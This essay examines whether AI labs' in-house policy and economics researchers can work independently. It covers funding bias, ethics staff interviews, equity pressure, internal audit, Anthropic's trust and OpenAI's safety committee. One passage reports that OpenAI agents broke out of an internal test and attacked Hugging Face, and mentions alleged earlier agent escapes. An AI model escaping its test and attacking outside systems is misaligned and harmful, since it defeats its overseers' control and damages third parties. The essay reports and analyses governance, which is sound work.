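The tobacco industry is the extreme case of corporate research funding, and its lesson is more about which questions get studied than about false results. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) retells the history from earlier scholarship, much of it based on documents released through litigation. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the American tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those responsible for public health, and they set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists.

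By 1986 the Council could claim to have spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Those figures were true, and the Abdallas don't doubt that much of the research was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They welcomed research that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court. Jurors in a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of every university and medical school the Council had supported.

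A referee who checked one of those papers on basic cancer biology would have found nothing wrong with it. The bias was in the choice of which projects to fund, and establishing the motive for that choice took decades and a series of lawsuits.

The Council's official purpose was to support research into tobacco and health, which is a reason to read a lab's research agenda with caution. A useful test of the Anthropic Institute would be to compare its agenda, including the awkward questions, with its finished studies in a few years and see which questions are missing.

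The Abdallas use the tobacco story to argue that large technology companies are distorting academic research on AI ethics. They found that the academics they discussed drafts with were defensive. Many could not see how funding would sway research, and thought peer review was enough protection. The Abdallas answer that medicine also has peer review, and did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money. Their answer seems right about the choice of research questions.

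The Abdallas concede that the comparison has weaknesses. They call it "polarizing and imperfect", and say they chose it partly because people react so strongly to tobacco. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. The tobacco companies also privately accepted the science they disputed in public. The Abdallas argue that money can distort research even when a company has no plan to manipulate anyone. They do not accuse technology companies of having such a plan, since proof of intent in the tobacco case came only from the industry's internal documents. This makes their claim more modest and also harder to refute.

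### Ethics staff in technology companies

Three interview studies describe how such pressures work day to day. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They call most of these interviewees "ethics owners", meaning staff responsible for ethics across a company. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke to 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, including four who worked in policy and three in law. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms.

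The interviewees largely agreed about incentives. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks. Rakova's interviewees most commonly said that their employers measured them on work that brings in revenue. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of them had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews. In Ali's study, product managers held the power, and they were usually friendly to ethics staff until a recommendation threatened to delay a launch.

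An employer can bias its research considerably by asking for more proof of harm than of benefit. One of Ali's interviewees, whom the study calls James, had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some features down to make them safer. To persuade anyone, it had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them, while nobody had to prove that the features were safe. James never saw evidence strong enough to make his team's case.

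Incentives also affected which questions got attention. Research teams in Rakova's study struggled to justify responsible AI projects when other projects fitted the company's existing goals better. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. In Rakova's study, some staff won support by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. Such arguments can work well for harms that would make headlines, but they are less help to somebody who wants to study a slow change in the labour market that no reporter could attribute to one firm.

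Metcalf and colleagues add that ethics owners often limit their proposals to what they think the market will allow. If so, staff might have little freedom of inquiry even at a company that never rejects a study, because they have stopped proposing the difficult ones.

The personal risks were greatest for people who wanted to stop a launch or product. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem around a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. He also thought that ethics staff were often too junior to tell teams to cancel a product. Others worried about their promotion prospects, and several interviewees said that people from marginalised groups bore more of this pressure. Frequent reorganisations made things worse by breaking up the relationships that ethics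 staff relied on. James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

These studies have a serious selection problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. The people under the tightest restrictions are therefore probably missing, and contented employees with no particular reason to talk to a researcher about obstacles may be missing too.

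The interviewees' jobs also differed from that of an economist at the Anthropic Institute. Most were trying to change products, and Rakova and colleagues deliberately excluded people in purely research roles. The interviews are therefore better evidence about influence and job security than about whether working in-house biases a researcher's findings.

Newer work has not removed these limits. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but practitioners often still lacked training and organisational support. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so most of what researchers know about this work comes from practitioners'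 own accounts.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) shows a problem with research done by a company's own staff. Its first author was also the company's AI Governance Officer, and the study drew on a workshop with eight colleagues. The participants knew about the dual role and were told that refusing to take part would not affect their jobs. But the group was too small for the officer to promise full anonymity in the survey. An employee who thought the company's AI governance was a sham would have had good reason not to say so.

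Still, the studies of ethics staff are some evidence against the strongest form of the critics' case, because they show that corporate employees can publish work that reflects badly on their industry. The review by Deng and colleagues has nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research. One of Ali's co-authors was at Google Research, and Rakova's included employees of Accenture and Spotify. Microsoft Research lists Metcalf and colleagues' paper on its website. Keeping the interviewees' companies anonymous probably helps, because an employer can more easily tolerate a paper about the industry's failings than one about its own.

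### From drug trials to policy papers

Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 does not transfer directly to an AI lab's policy papers. As *Epistemic Corruption* explains, most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool. Trials also have measurable outcomes, such as how many patients survived. A paper on whether governments should license advanced AI has no such outcome, and two competent authors might disagree about licensing without either being biased. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges that even within medicine, researchers know less about the effects of funding on laboratory science than on trials, though it finds the existing information "not reassuring".

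Favourable results are also harder to identify in AI policy research than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work, while an AI company may want the public to believe that its models are safe, powerful enough to be worth buying, and perhaps dangerous enough that lawmakers should hold smaller rivals to expensive rules. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by Claude suited both the company and its critics. Anyone classifying lab papers as favourable or unfavourable to their sponsors would have to make many disputable judgements.

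This makes bias in policy research harder to prove, but not less likely. In a drug trial, the protocol and the table of results limit what authors can plausibly write. Even so, industry authors were less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their results. Policy papers depend much more on interpretation, so their authors have more room to favour the sponsor, probably without noticing.

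The problem probably varies with the kind of work. Counting how many conversations with Claude concern medical advice leaves little room for interpretation, although somebody still has to define the categories. There is much more room for it in a policy argument, such as OpenAI's that labs should report signs of recursive self-improvement. Readers could reasonably trust an in-house team's measurements more than its recommendations, and be most careful when one paper contains both.

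Researchers could test some of this directly by adapting the design of *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of review articles about artificially sweetened drinks. The study compared reviews by sponsor and by their authors' financial interests, and checked whether each review's conclusions agreed with its own results. It also repeated the analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding, in case industry had secretly paid for some of them. Review articles are closer to policy papers than clinical trials are, since both involve weighing other people's evidence. Coders could read a set of papers on AI and jobs without knowing who wrote them, and judge whether the recommendations followed from the findings. Researchers could then compare the results for papers from labs and universities.

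However, such a test could not cover research that relies on access only a lab has. That access is the best reason to do research inside a lab, but it also makes bias in the research hardest to detect. Lundh and colleagues had a comparison group because people other than manufacturers also run drug trials. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its study of 15,000 internal tasks, so there is no independent result to compare it with.

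### Who pays for outside research

Researchers at universities and non-profits, the obvious alternatives if employment compromises research, also need money. The Abdallas examined the tenure-track computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 58% (19 of 33) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. When they also counted graduate funding from such companies and any past employment there, including internships, the share rose to 97% (32 of 33).

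The 97% figure probably overstates how common these ties are. One internship was enough to count a professor as connected, but the Abdallas needed fairly full information about a career to count anyone as unconnected. They could not classify a third of the ethics researchers, and they confirmed ties for 65% of the whole group. Direct funding was also no more common among ethics researchers than among AI researchers in general, where 48 of the 83 with known funding had received it. That pattern fits the explanation that companies fund the field they work in better than the explanation that they single out their critics. The Abdallas also did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions.

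The Abdallas' tobacco material gives a clearer example of a funder's power over outsiders. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. In retaliation, Imperial Tobacco withheld the money it had regularly given to the law faculty's annual conference. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city, got about a third of its funding from industry. The Abdallas think it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing that money doesn't affect what the institute does in public. They disclose that one of them was partly funded by Vector and had been an intern at Google.

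Contracts can restrict academics too. Devji and Busse (2017) write in *Cochrane in CORR* that drug and device companies commonly have publication agreements that limit the independence of the academics they fund. Readers cannot tell from a university affiliation on a paper whether its authors signed such an agreement.

Research funded by private philanthropy can still have ties to the industry. The Abdallas cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should support. A donor who holds shares in an AI company has a financial interest in its success even if the company has no say in the grants. Critics of the industry can also have funders with a stake in the outcome. When Campaign for Accountability published a report on academics funded by Google, Google replied that the group's own funders included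 Oracle, a company with reasons to want Google hurt. Google had a point, but by the same reasoning readers should discount research that Google pays for.

AI labs now fund a significant amount of outside policy research. OpenAI's grants to 14 projects and Anthropic's $200 million fund support researchers whom no manager at the lab can dismiss. But Anthropic wrote the research agenda for its fund, so it keeps much of its influence over the questions. Such a grant protects a researcher's findings more than it widens the choice of subject.

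Outside researchers have conflicts of interest too, but they are better placed than employees to work independently. A tenured professor who offends one company can lose a grant but keep her job, students and other funders. An economist at a lab depends on one company for her salary, data and permission to publish, and can lose all three at once. Outsiders also get their money from different funders, so their biases may partly cancel out, whereas a lab's researchers all share one employer.

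The Abdallas admit that critical work on AI companies' systems is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. The Abdallas would like the law to make companies give unaffiliated researchers access.

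## How budgets, reporting lines and charters shape autonomy

A lab economist depends on one company for her salary, her data and permission to publish, but one manager does not have to control all three. People who think a company can design for independence start from that possibility. They largely accept the critics' account of how employers influence research, but they don't think employment itself is the problem. Governments pay judges and still regularly lose cases in front of them. An American federal judge can rule against the president without worrying about her income, because Congress cannot cut her pay and can remove her only by impeachment.

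A policy researcher will never have that much protection, and probably shouldn't, since companies need to be able to replace people who do bad work. But management could hand over some decisions about her work and keep the rest. The most important decisions are about her team's budget and headcount, its data and computing power, her pay and dismissal, who sees her reports before anyone edits them, and which part of the company she works in.

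### Budgets, data and computing power

Whoever sets a team's budget and headcount influences which questions it studies, even before anyone proposes a study. Following the same workers for three years, for example, takes three years of funding. If management reviews the budget every quarter, the team's leader has good reason to choose shorter studies and to avoid displeasing management. Management can also shrink a team without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. A budget fixed for several years would relieve much of this pressure, but it would also make it harder for the company to move money away from a team doing poor work.

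A company can fund a project generously and still stop it by withholding the records it needs. A product head who can refuse queries about her product can in effect veto research on it. A better rule would require her to give a written reason and let the researcher appeal to somebody outside the product group. Most policy research needs far less computing power than model training, but somebody still has to approve the computing power for a study in which Claude reads 250,000 conversations.

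A lab can promise a team a budget and not deliver it, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team's technical safety researchers, about 25 of them by the end, looked for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to that. He relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, who feared for their jobs or equity, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

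One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The team therefore could not tell whether to plan for 20% or 1% in its first year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total.

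In practice the team's share came out of the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Five of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its chips. Another source thought the team had been short of chips from the start.

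So the team had a public promise, but no agreed way to measure it and no schedule. Making the promise public did little to enforce it, because outsiders could not see that OpenAI was falling short. A binding version would state the amount in chip-hours, the dates, and who may approve exceptions, and the company would publish how much the team used. Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week, which is the right sort of figure to publish regularly. For a policy team, the equivalent would be a number of posts and a budget for a fixed period.

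### Pay and dismissal

The pressure from pay is easier to calculate. A hypothetical researcher has a salary of $300,000 and $1.2 million of company shares, which vest in equal parts at the end of each year for four years. If she leaves or loses her job after one year, she keeps $300,000 of shares and forfeits $900,000, or three years' salary.

If she left after two years, she would forfeit $600,000, and after three years $300,000, so the pressure should ease with time. But a company can grant new shares each year, each with a new vesting period. The share price may also rise. If it tripled during her first year, she would have $2.7 million at stake, or nine years' salary.

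Suppose the first quarter of her shares has just vested, and she thinks publishing a certain finding would add ten percentage points to her chance of being dismissed before the next quarter vests. At the original share price, publishing has an expected cost to her of $90,000 in equity, not counting any lost salary. She may publish anyway, but even if nobody threatens her, she will probably check first whether milder wording would do.

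The shares also give her a direct interest in the company's value, though this probably matters less. If her paper lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $12,000 across the whole grant, and few economics papers could move the price that much. Most of the pressure comes from the risk to her job, which is also what a company can most easily reduce. It could pay policy researchers wholly in cash, or let their shares vest in full if it dismisses them for anything except misconduct. It could also require a director's consent before dismissing a researcher within a year of a critical publication. Each of these protections would make it harder to remove someone who was merely mediocre.

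The example assumes that vested shares are safe, but the exit agreements Kahn described once allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity from people who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the documents.

### Drafts and reporting lines

Directors who see a report only after the communications staff have revised it can't know what the researcher originally found. If one director or auditor receives the first full draft at the same time as management, managers can still edit the public version, but somebody with power over them can see what they changed. This costs almost nothing and works for confidential findings too, but the public still sees only the edited version.

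A researcher's department determines her manager's goals. If she reports to the head of public policy, her manager's success depends on persuading legislators of the company's position, and a study that undermines that position makes the manager's job harder. If she works in a product group, she hears about launches early from her manager, whose performance review may depend on them.

Putting safety staff inside a research division involves a similar trade-off. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese and expanded her job to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. He may well be right, but Glaese is now also responsible for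 research, so she has to weigh the safety engineers' objections against her other goals.

A researcher who reports to the board doesn't answer to any of these managers. But outside directors work part-time and don't attend the weekly meetings where most product decisions take shape, so she might be very well protected and still not learn about a launch until it is public.

### Four working models

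Other institutions also pay people to criticise them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance calling for *effective challenge* of banks' financial models, meaning criticism by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. An organisation's *internal audit* unit checks whether its risk controls work and reports to the board. The International Monetary Fund has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001 to review its work. A trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, which decides appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram.

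| Institution | Appointment | Money | Access | Publication | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge in banks | Management picks reviewers, preferably people who did not build the model | The bank's own budget; pay should reward critical review | The model, its data and its documentation | None, though supervisors can read the reviews | Management |
| Internal audit | The board approves the chief auditor | The board approves the budget | Unrestricted in principle | Usually only to the board and management | The board decides on the chief auditor |
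| IMF Independent Evaluation Office | The Executive Board picks the director, who picks the staff | The Executive Board approves a budget drawn up outside management's process | IMF records and staff, with limits on confidential material | Strong presumption that reports come out | The Executive Board can dismiss the director |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs chose the early members; trustees formally appoint them | Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised $150 million more in 2022 | What Meta supplies | The board publishes its own decisions | Trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not for how they decide cases |

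The bank reviewers look weakest in this table, since management hires, pays and can dismiss them. The 2011 guidance was meant to compensate by combining incentives to criticise, the competence to do it well, and enough influence to get problems fixed. Under the guidance, separate reporting lines matter mainly because they improve the incentives. Banks also have an outside supervisor who can ask to see the reviewers' work. An AI lab that copied only the internal arrangement would lack this outside supervision, which is the stronger safeguard.

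The IMF's arrangement protects its evaluators much better. The director of the evaluation office serves a single six-year term and cannot join the regular staff afterwards, so she has no reappointment or later IMF job to seek. The office still had trouble getting evidence. In its 2016 report on the crises in Greece, Ireland and Portugal, it complained that staff had prepared many documents outside the regular channels and that it could not find written records on some sensitive matters. A research unit at an AI lab could easily have the same trouble if executives settle questions in private chats.

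Meta cannot take back the money it has put into the trust that funds the Oversight Board, although it can decline to add more. In October 2021 the board reported that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The board's members had secure funding and could criticise the company publicly, but they still depended on it for the facts. Policy researchers inside a lab, by contrast, can see a great deal but have little protection if they write about it.

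### Auditors for AI companies

The most detailed proposals for adapting internal audit to AI come from Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) starts from a scheme common in banking. In the *first line*, the people who build and sell products, such as research leads and product managers, manage the risks of their own work. The *second line*, mainly risk, legal and compliance staff, advises them and challenges their decisions. The *third line* is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

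Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid putting ethics, policy and governance teams in the second line, which handles risk management, because such teams rarely see that as their job. This seems sensible for researchers, who would have less time for broader questions if they had to approve launches. But it leaves them outside the three lines model, without the direct access to the board that internal auditors have.

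In a second paper making the case for auditors, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that outside directors depend on what executives choose to tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust the risk officer's methods. Researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying test result, perhaps without realising it, and an auditor who sat in on the discussion could challenge their interpretation. Schuett also suggests that auditors could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

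Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction and could delay releases, that few people know both AI and auditing, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. There is also little evidence that the approach works. In his earlier paper, he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, although 75% of respondents in a large international survey of internal auditors said their organisations used them. There is somewhat more evidence for audit itself. A survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but the survey did not show that risk actually fell.

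In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance, such as who may override a safety committee. They expect governance audits to be the cheapest, to cause the least delay, and to stay valid longest, because governance changes more slowly than models. They see advantages in an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and can decide how much sensitive information each one needs.

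Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risks, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues. The companies can use an internal team or an outside firm for these checks. Schuett thinks outsiders should complement internal auditors. METR and three other organisations might do this at OpenAI under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

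A governance audit could cover policy research fairly easily, though none of these proposals is mainly about it. Auditors could examine a year's data requests and drafts submitted for review, count those that managers refused, delayed or changed, and record the reasons. They would not have to decide whether the economics was right. A director could then see, for example, that studies of job losses had taken four times as long to clear as studies of productivity.

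### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust* under Delaware law, so its trustees must serve a stated purpose instead of particular beneficiaries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is designed to have five trustees. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it explained that trustees have no financial stake in the company and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trustees also advise the board and the leadership.

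The trust's main power is to elect and remove certain directors, who now make up a majority of the board. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out in its account of the company's filing to go public, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

The trust's board majority may also be less secure than it sounds. Three of the seven directors answer to the trust alone and other shareholders elect three more, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control that committee. If this is right, the founders could block the trust's choice for the deciding seat. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' reports, so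 the details need some caution, but they fit with The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from the usual independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

The trust offers only very indirect help to a policy researcher whose paper is stuck in review. Its disclosed powers don't include setting her budget, ordering publication or reinstating her if she loses her job. The trustees could ask the leadership about the paper, and they could ultimately replace directors, though they are unlikely to go that far over one working paper. They would be more useful if someone told them about a pattern of such cases. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

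When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's position became firmer in 2025, when OpenAI agreed its new corporate structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that formally controls the business. He isn't a director of the business, but he may attend all its board meetings and see the information the board gets about AI safety decisions. When a reporter asked whether the committee had ever halted a release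 or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has used its formal power to do either.

The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. That remit is wider than a power to delay launches, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the difference matters. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test, and one of the two models involved was not publicly available, so delaying its launch would not have prevented the attack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had missed earlier signs of agents escaping. The suit blamed a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI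 over Hugging Face hack*. It is unclear how much the committee knew about the tests beforehand.

At least one committee member speaks freely about OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the company until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. The next day he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Few staff economists could write that about their employer in their first week, but Christiano's statement does not show that OpenAI does what the committee wants.

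Neither company appears to have given its policy researchers a standing right to take a finding to these bodies. Anthropic's trust did contribute to the Institute's research agenda, and Brundage advised OpenAI's board, but that was part of his job as a senior adviser. A junior economist would presumably have to go through her manager, who might be the person she wanted to complain about. Both companies could fix this by adding one sentence to a charter, provided the committee had staff to read what researchers sent.

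### Free and ignored

The usual objection to separating researchers from management is that they lose influence, because product managers stop inviting them to meetings and executives treat their reports as outside criticism. People in other industries often complain that internal auditors intervene too late, as Schuett notes, but they also complain that auditors side with managers instead of monitoring them.

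Meta's Oversight Board shows how an independent body can lack influence over policy. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board publicly criticized the company in April for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure, but by then the new rules had been in force for months. The IMF's evaluators have had a milder version of the problem. In 2018 an outside panel led by Donald Kaberuka reviewed the evaluation office and looked for ways to get the IMF to act on more of the office's recommendations.

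This is a serious objection, but it assumes that people inside the hierarchy have influence, and many don't. The Superalignment team was part of OpenAI's research organisation and still could not get its chips. By its members' account, it lacked a powerful ally after November 2023. James, the intern in Ali's study, worked directly with product teams and never managed to slow a feature down.

An institution can also require decision-makers to respond to researchers without giving the researchers a veto. Meta must respond publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, but may reject them. After the IMF's Executive Board endorses recommendations from the fund's evaluators, management draws up a plan to carry them out. A lab could similarly require the head of a product to reply in writing to a relevant study before launch. The product head might reject the study for good reasons,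 but would have to read it, and a director could later compare those reasons with what happened.

Staff rotation would help too. A researcher might spend a year with a product team to learn how it makes decisions, then return to the separate unit. But she might go easy on people she hopes to work for again, which is presumably why the IMF bars its chief evaluator from joining the staff.

The objection is therefore much stronger against moving a whole unit out of the company than against protecting particular decisions. A researcher can attend the launch meeting every week even if someone other than the launch manager sets her pay, and she can use the company's data and still send her draft to a director. The managers whose work she studies probably shouldn't decide her pay, her dismissal or what she publishes, but she needs to share meetings and data with them.

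### A checklist, applied to the Anthropic Institute

A reader can judge a research unit's autonomy by who makes each of these decisions and whether the company has put that in writing. The Anthropic Institute is a useful case because its stated aims are ambitious and Anthropic has published a fair amount about it.

| Question | A reassuring answer | The Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget and headcount, and for how long? | A published sum for several years | No published sum or term; Clark expected the staff of about 30 to double each year |
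| Who can refuse data or computing power? | Someone outside the product group, who gives written reasons | Staff have inside access; no published appeal against a refusal |
| Who decides pay and dismissal? | A panel that includes a director or an outsider | No published rule for staff |
| Who sees the unedited report? | A director or auditor, at the same time as management | The trust helped with the agenda; no published right to drafts |
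| Who can delay or stop publication? | A named person, on listed grounds and by a deadline | Outside partners have four listed grounds; staff have no published equivalent |
| Is research separate from advocacy? | Separate managers and separate goals | Yes, though Clark used to run public policy |
| Must anyone reply to a finding? | A written reply before the decision | A general promise that findings will inform what the company does |
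| Who can close the unit or remove its head? | The board, with public reasons | No published rule |

The Institute does well on separation from advocacy and on access to data. On most of the other questions, Anthropic announced aims and appointments but no rules. The Institute's record of publishing awkward numbers suggests that its staff have real freedom in their work. Some rules may exist internally, but outsiders can't hold the company to rules it hasn't published.

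Jack Clark's position partly makes up for this. He is one of seven co-founders who vote together through a company called Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. He also held about 242 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Other executives would find it very hard to deny his team money or staff against his wishes. But he also has a financial conflict of interest, since a finding that seriously hurt Anthropic could cost him more than any economist on his staff will ever earn. And the Institute's protection depends on him personally, much as the Superalignment team's chips depended on Sutskever.

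## Whether labs hold back unwelcome findings

An AI company has good reasons to review what its employees publish. A study of how people use a chatbot can reveal a customer's plans, an unreleased product or a way to bypass safeguards, and competitors can read it as well as legislators. Hardly anyone thinks employees should be free to publish such information.

The company also has to answer for the paper. Journalists and legislators tend to treat a study by a lab's economists as the lab's own view, even if it carries a disclaimer. If an employee writes that the company's chatbot is harming teenagers, for example, a plaintiff can use the paper to argue that the company knew about the harm and kept selling the product. A company preparing to list its shares also has to consider that investors might sue over a forecast that turns out badly wrong.

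A weak study can do more damage when it comes from a lab, because few outsiders can check it. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, quotes Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026. She warned that records of chatbot use don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. A manager who sends back a draft that claims they do is doing what a good editor would do.

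In a 2025 message to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company has to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore adds in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon wanted OpenAI to "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. He has a point, since a chemical company that discovered a leak should do more than publish a paper about it.

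Managers can also argue that a right to withhold some findings leads to more research. Tiku notes that over the past decade, employees of social media companies have alleged, or leaked evidence, that their employers kept research on harm to users private. An executive who watched this happen might decide to disclose such research in future, or to stop funding it. She has less reason to stop funding it if she keeps some control over which findings are published.

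The weakness in this argument is that several of these reasons apply mainly to bad news. A finding that chatbots are eliminating junior jobs might help a plaintiff and needs a solution, while a finding that they save office workers an hour a day is unlikely to help a plaintiff and needs no solution. If the paper on junior jobs has to wait until the company can announce a retraining scheme, the paper on saved time may come out a year earlier. The public would then hear the good news first, even if the reviewers were entirely sincere.

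### How true papers can add up to a false picture

Suppose a lab completes 20 sound studies of AI's effects on work, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable. If it publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, the public would see 12 correct studies, 75% of them favourable, compared with 50% of all the studies the lab completed.

In this example, a favourable study has a 90% chance of being published and an unfavourable one has a 30% chance. Because favourable studies are three times as likely to be published, the odds that a study is favourable rise from 1:1 among all studies to 3:1 among published ones. A reader who knew that factor of three could correct for the selection by dividing the published odds by it. But calculating the factor requires information about the unpublished studies, which only the company can see.

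The published papers do not reveal the ratio, because a lab that ignores results when it decides what to publish can produce the same record:

| | Lab that favours good news | Lab that ignores the result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies completed | 10 | 15 |
| Unfavourable studies completed | 10 | 5 |
| Share of favourable studies published | 90% | 60% |
| Share of unfavourable studies published | 30% | 60% |
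| What the public sees | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable |
| True favourable share | 50% | 75% |

Researchers may leave a study unpublished because they changed jobs or lost interest, so neither a set of favorable publications nor a number of unpublished drafts proves that a lab suppresses unwelcome findings. An outsider would have to know what the drafts found and why each one went unpublished.

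Delay distorts the record in the same way until the findings are published. If the first lab released its eight missing studies two years later, its record would then be accurate, but a legislature that had voted in the meantime would have relied on the more favorable version.

### OpenAI's economists

The most detailed recent allegation of this kind concerns OpenAI's economic research team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, an undated job advertisement, shows what the company wanted from its economists when they belonged to Brundage's Policy Research team. The recruit would evaluate "potential policies to mitigate harmful impacts", run experiments on matters such as job satisfaction and the loss of skills, and work on how the speed, order and pricing of releases could reduce the risk of greater inequality and concentrated power. The work on releases could easily have led to advice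 to release a product more slowly.

The best-known paper from this period is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which Mishkin wrote with Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Daniel Rock. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These figures measure exposure, meaning whether a model could speed up a task, and do not predict job losses. A company worried about bad press might still have preferred not to publish them.

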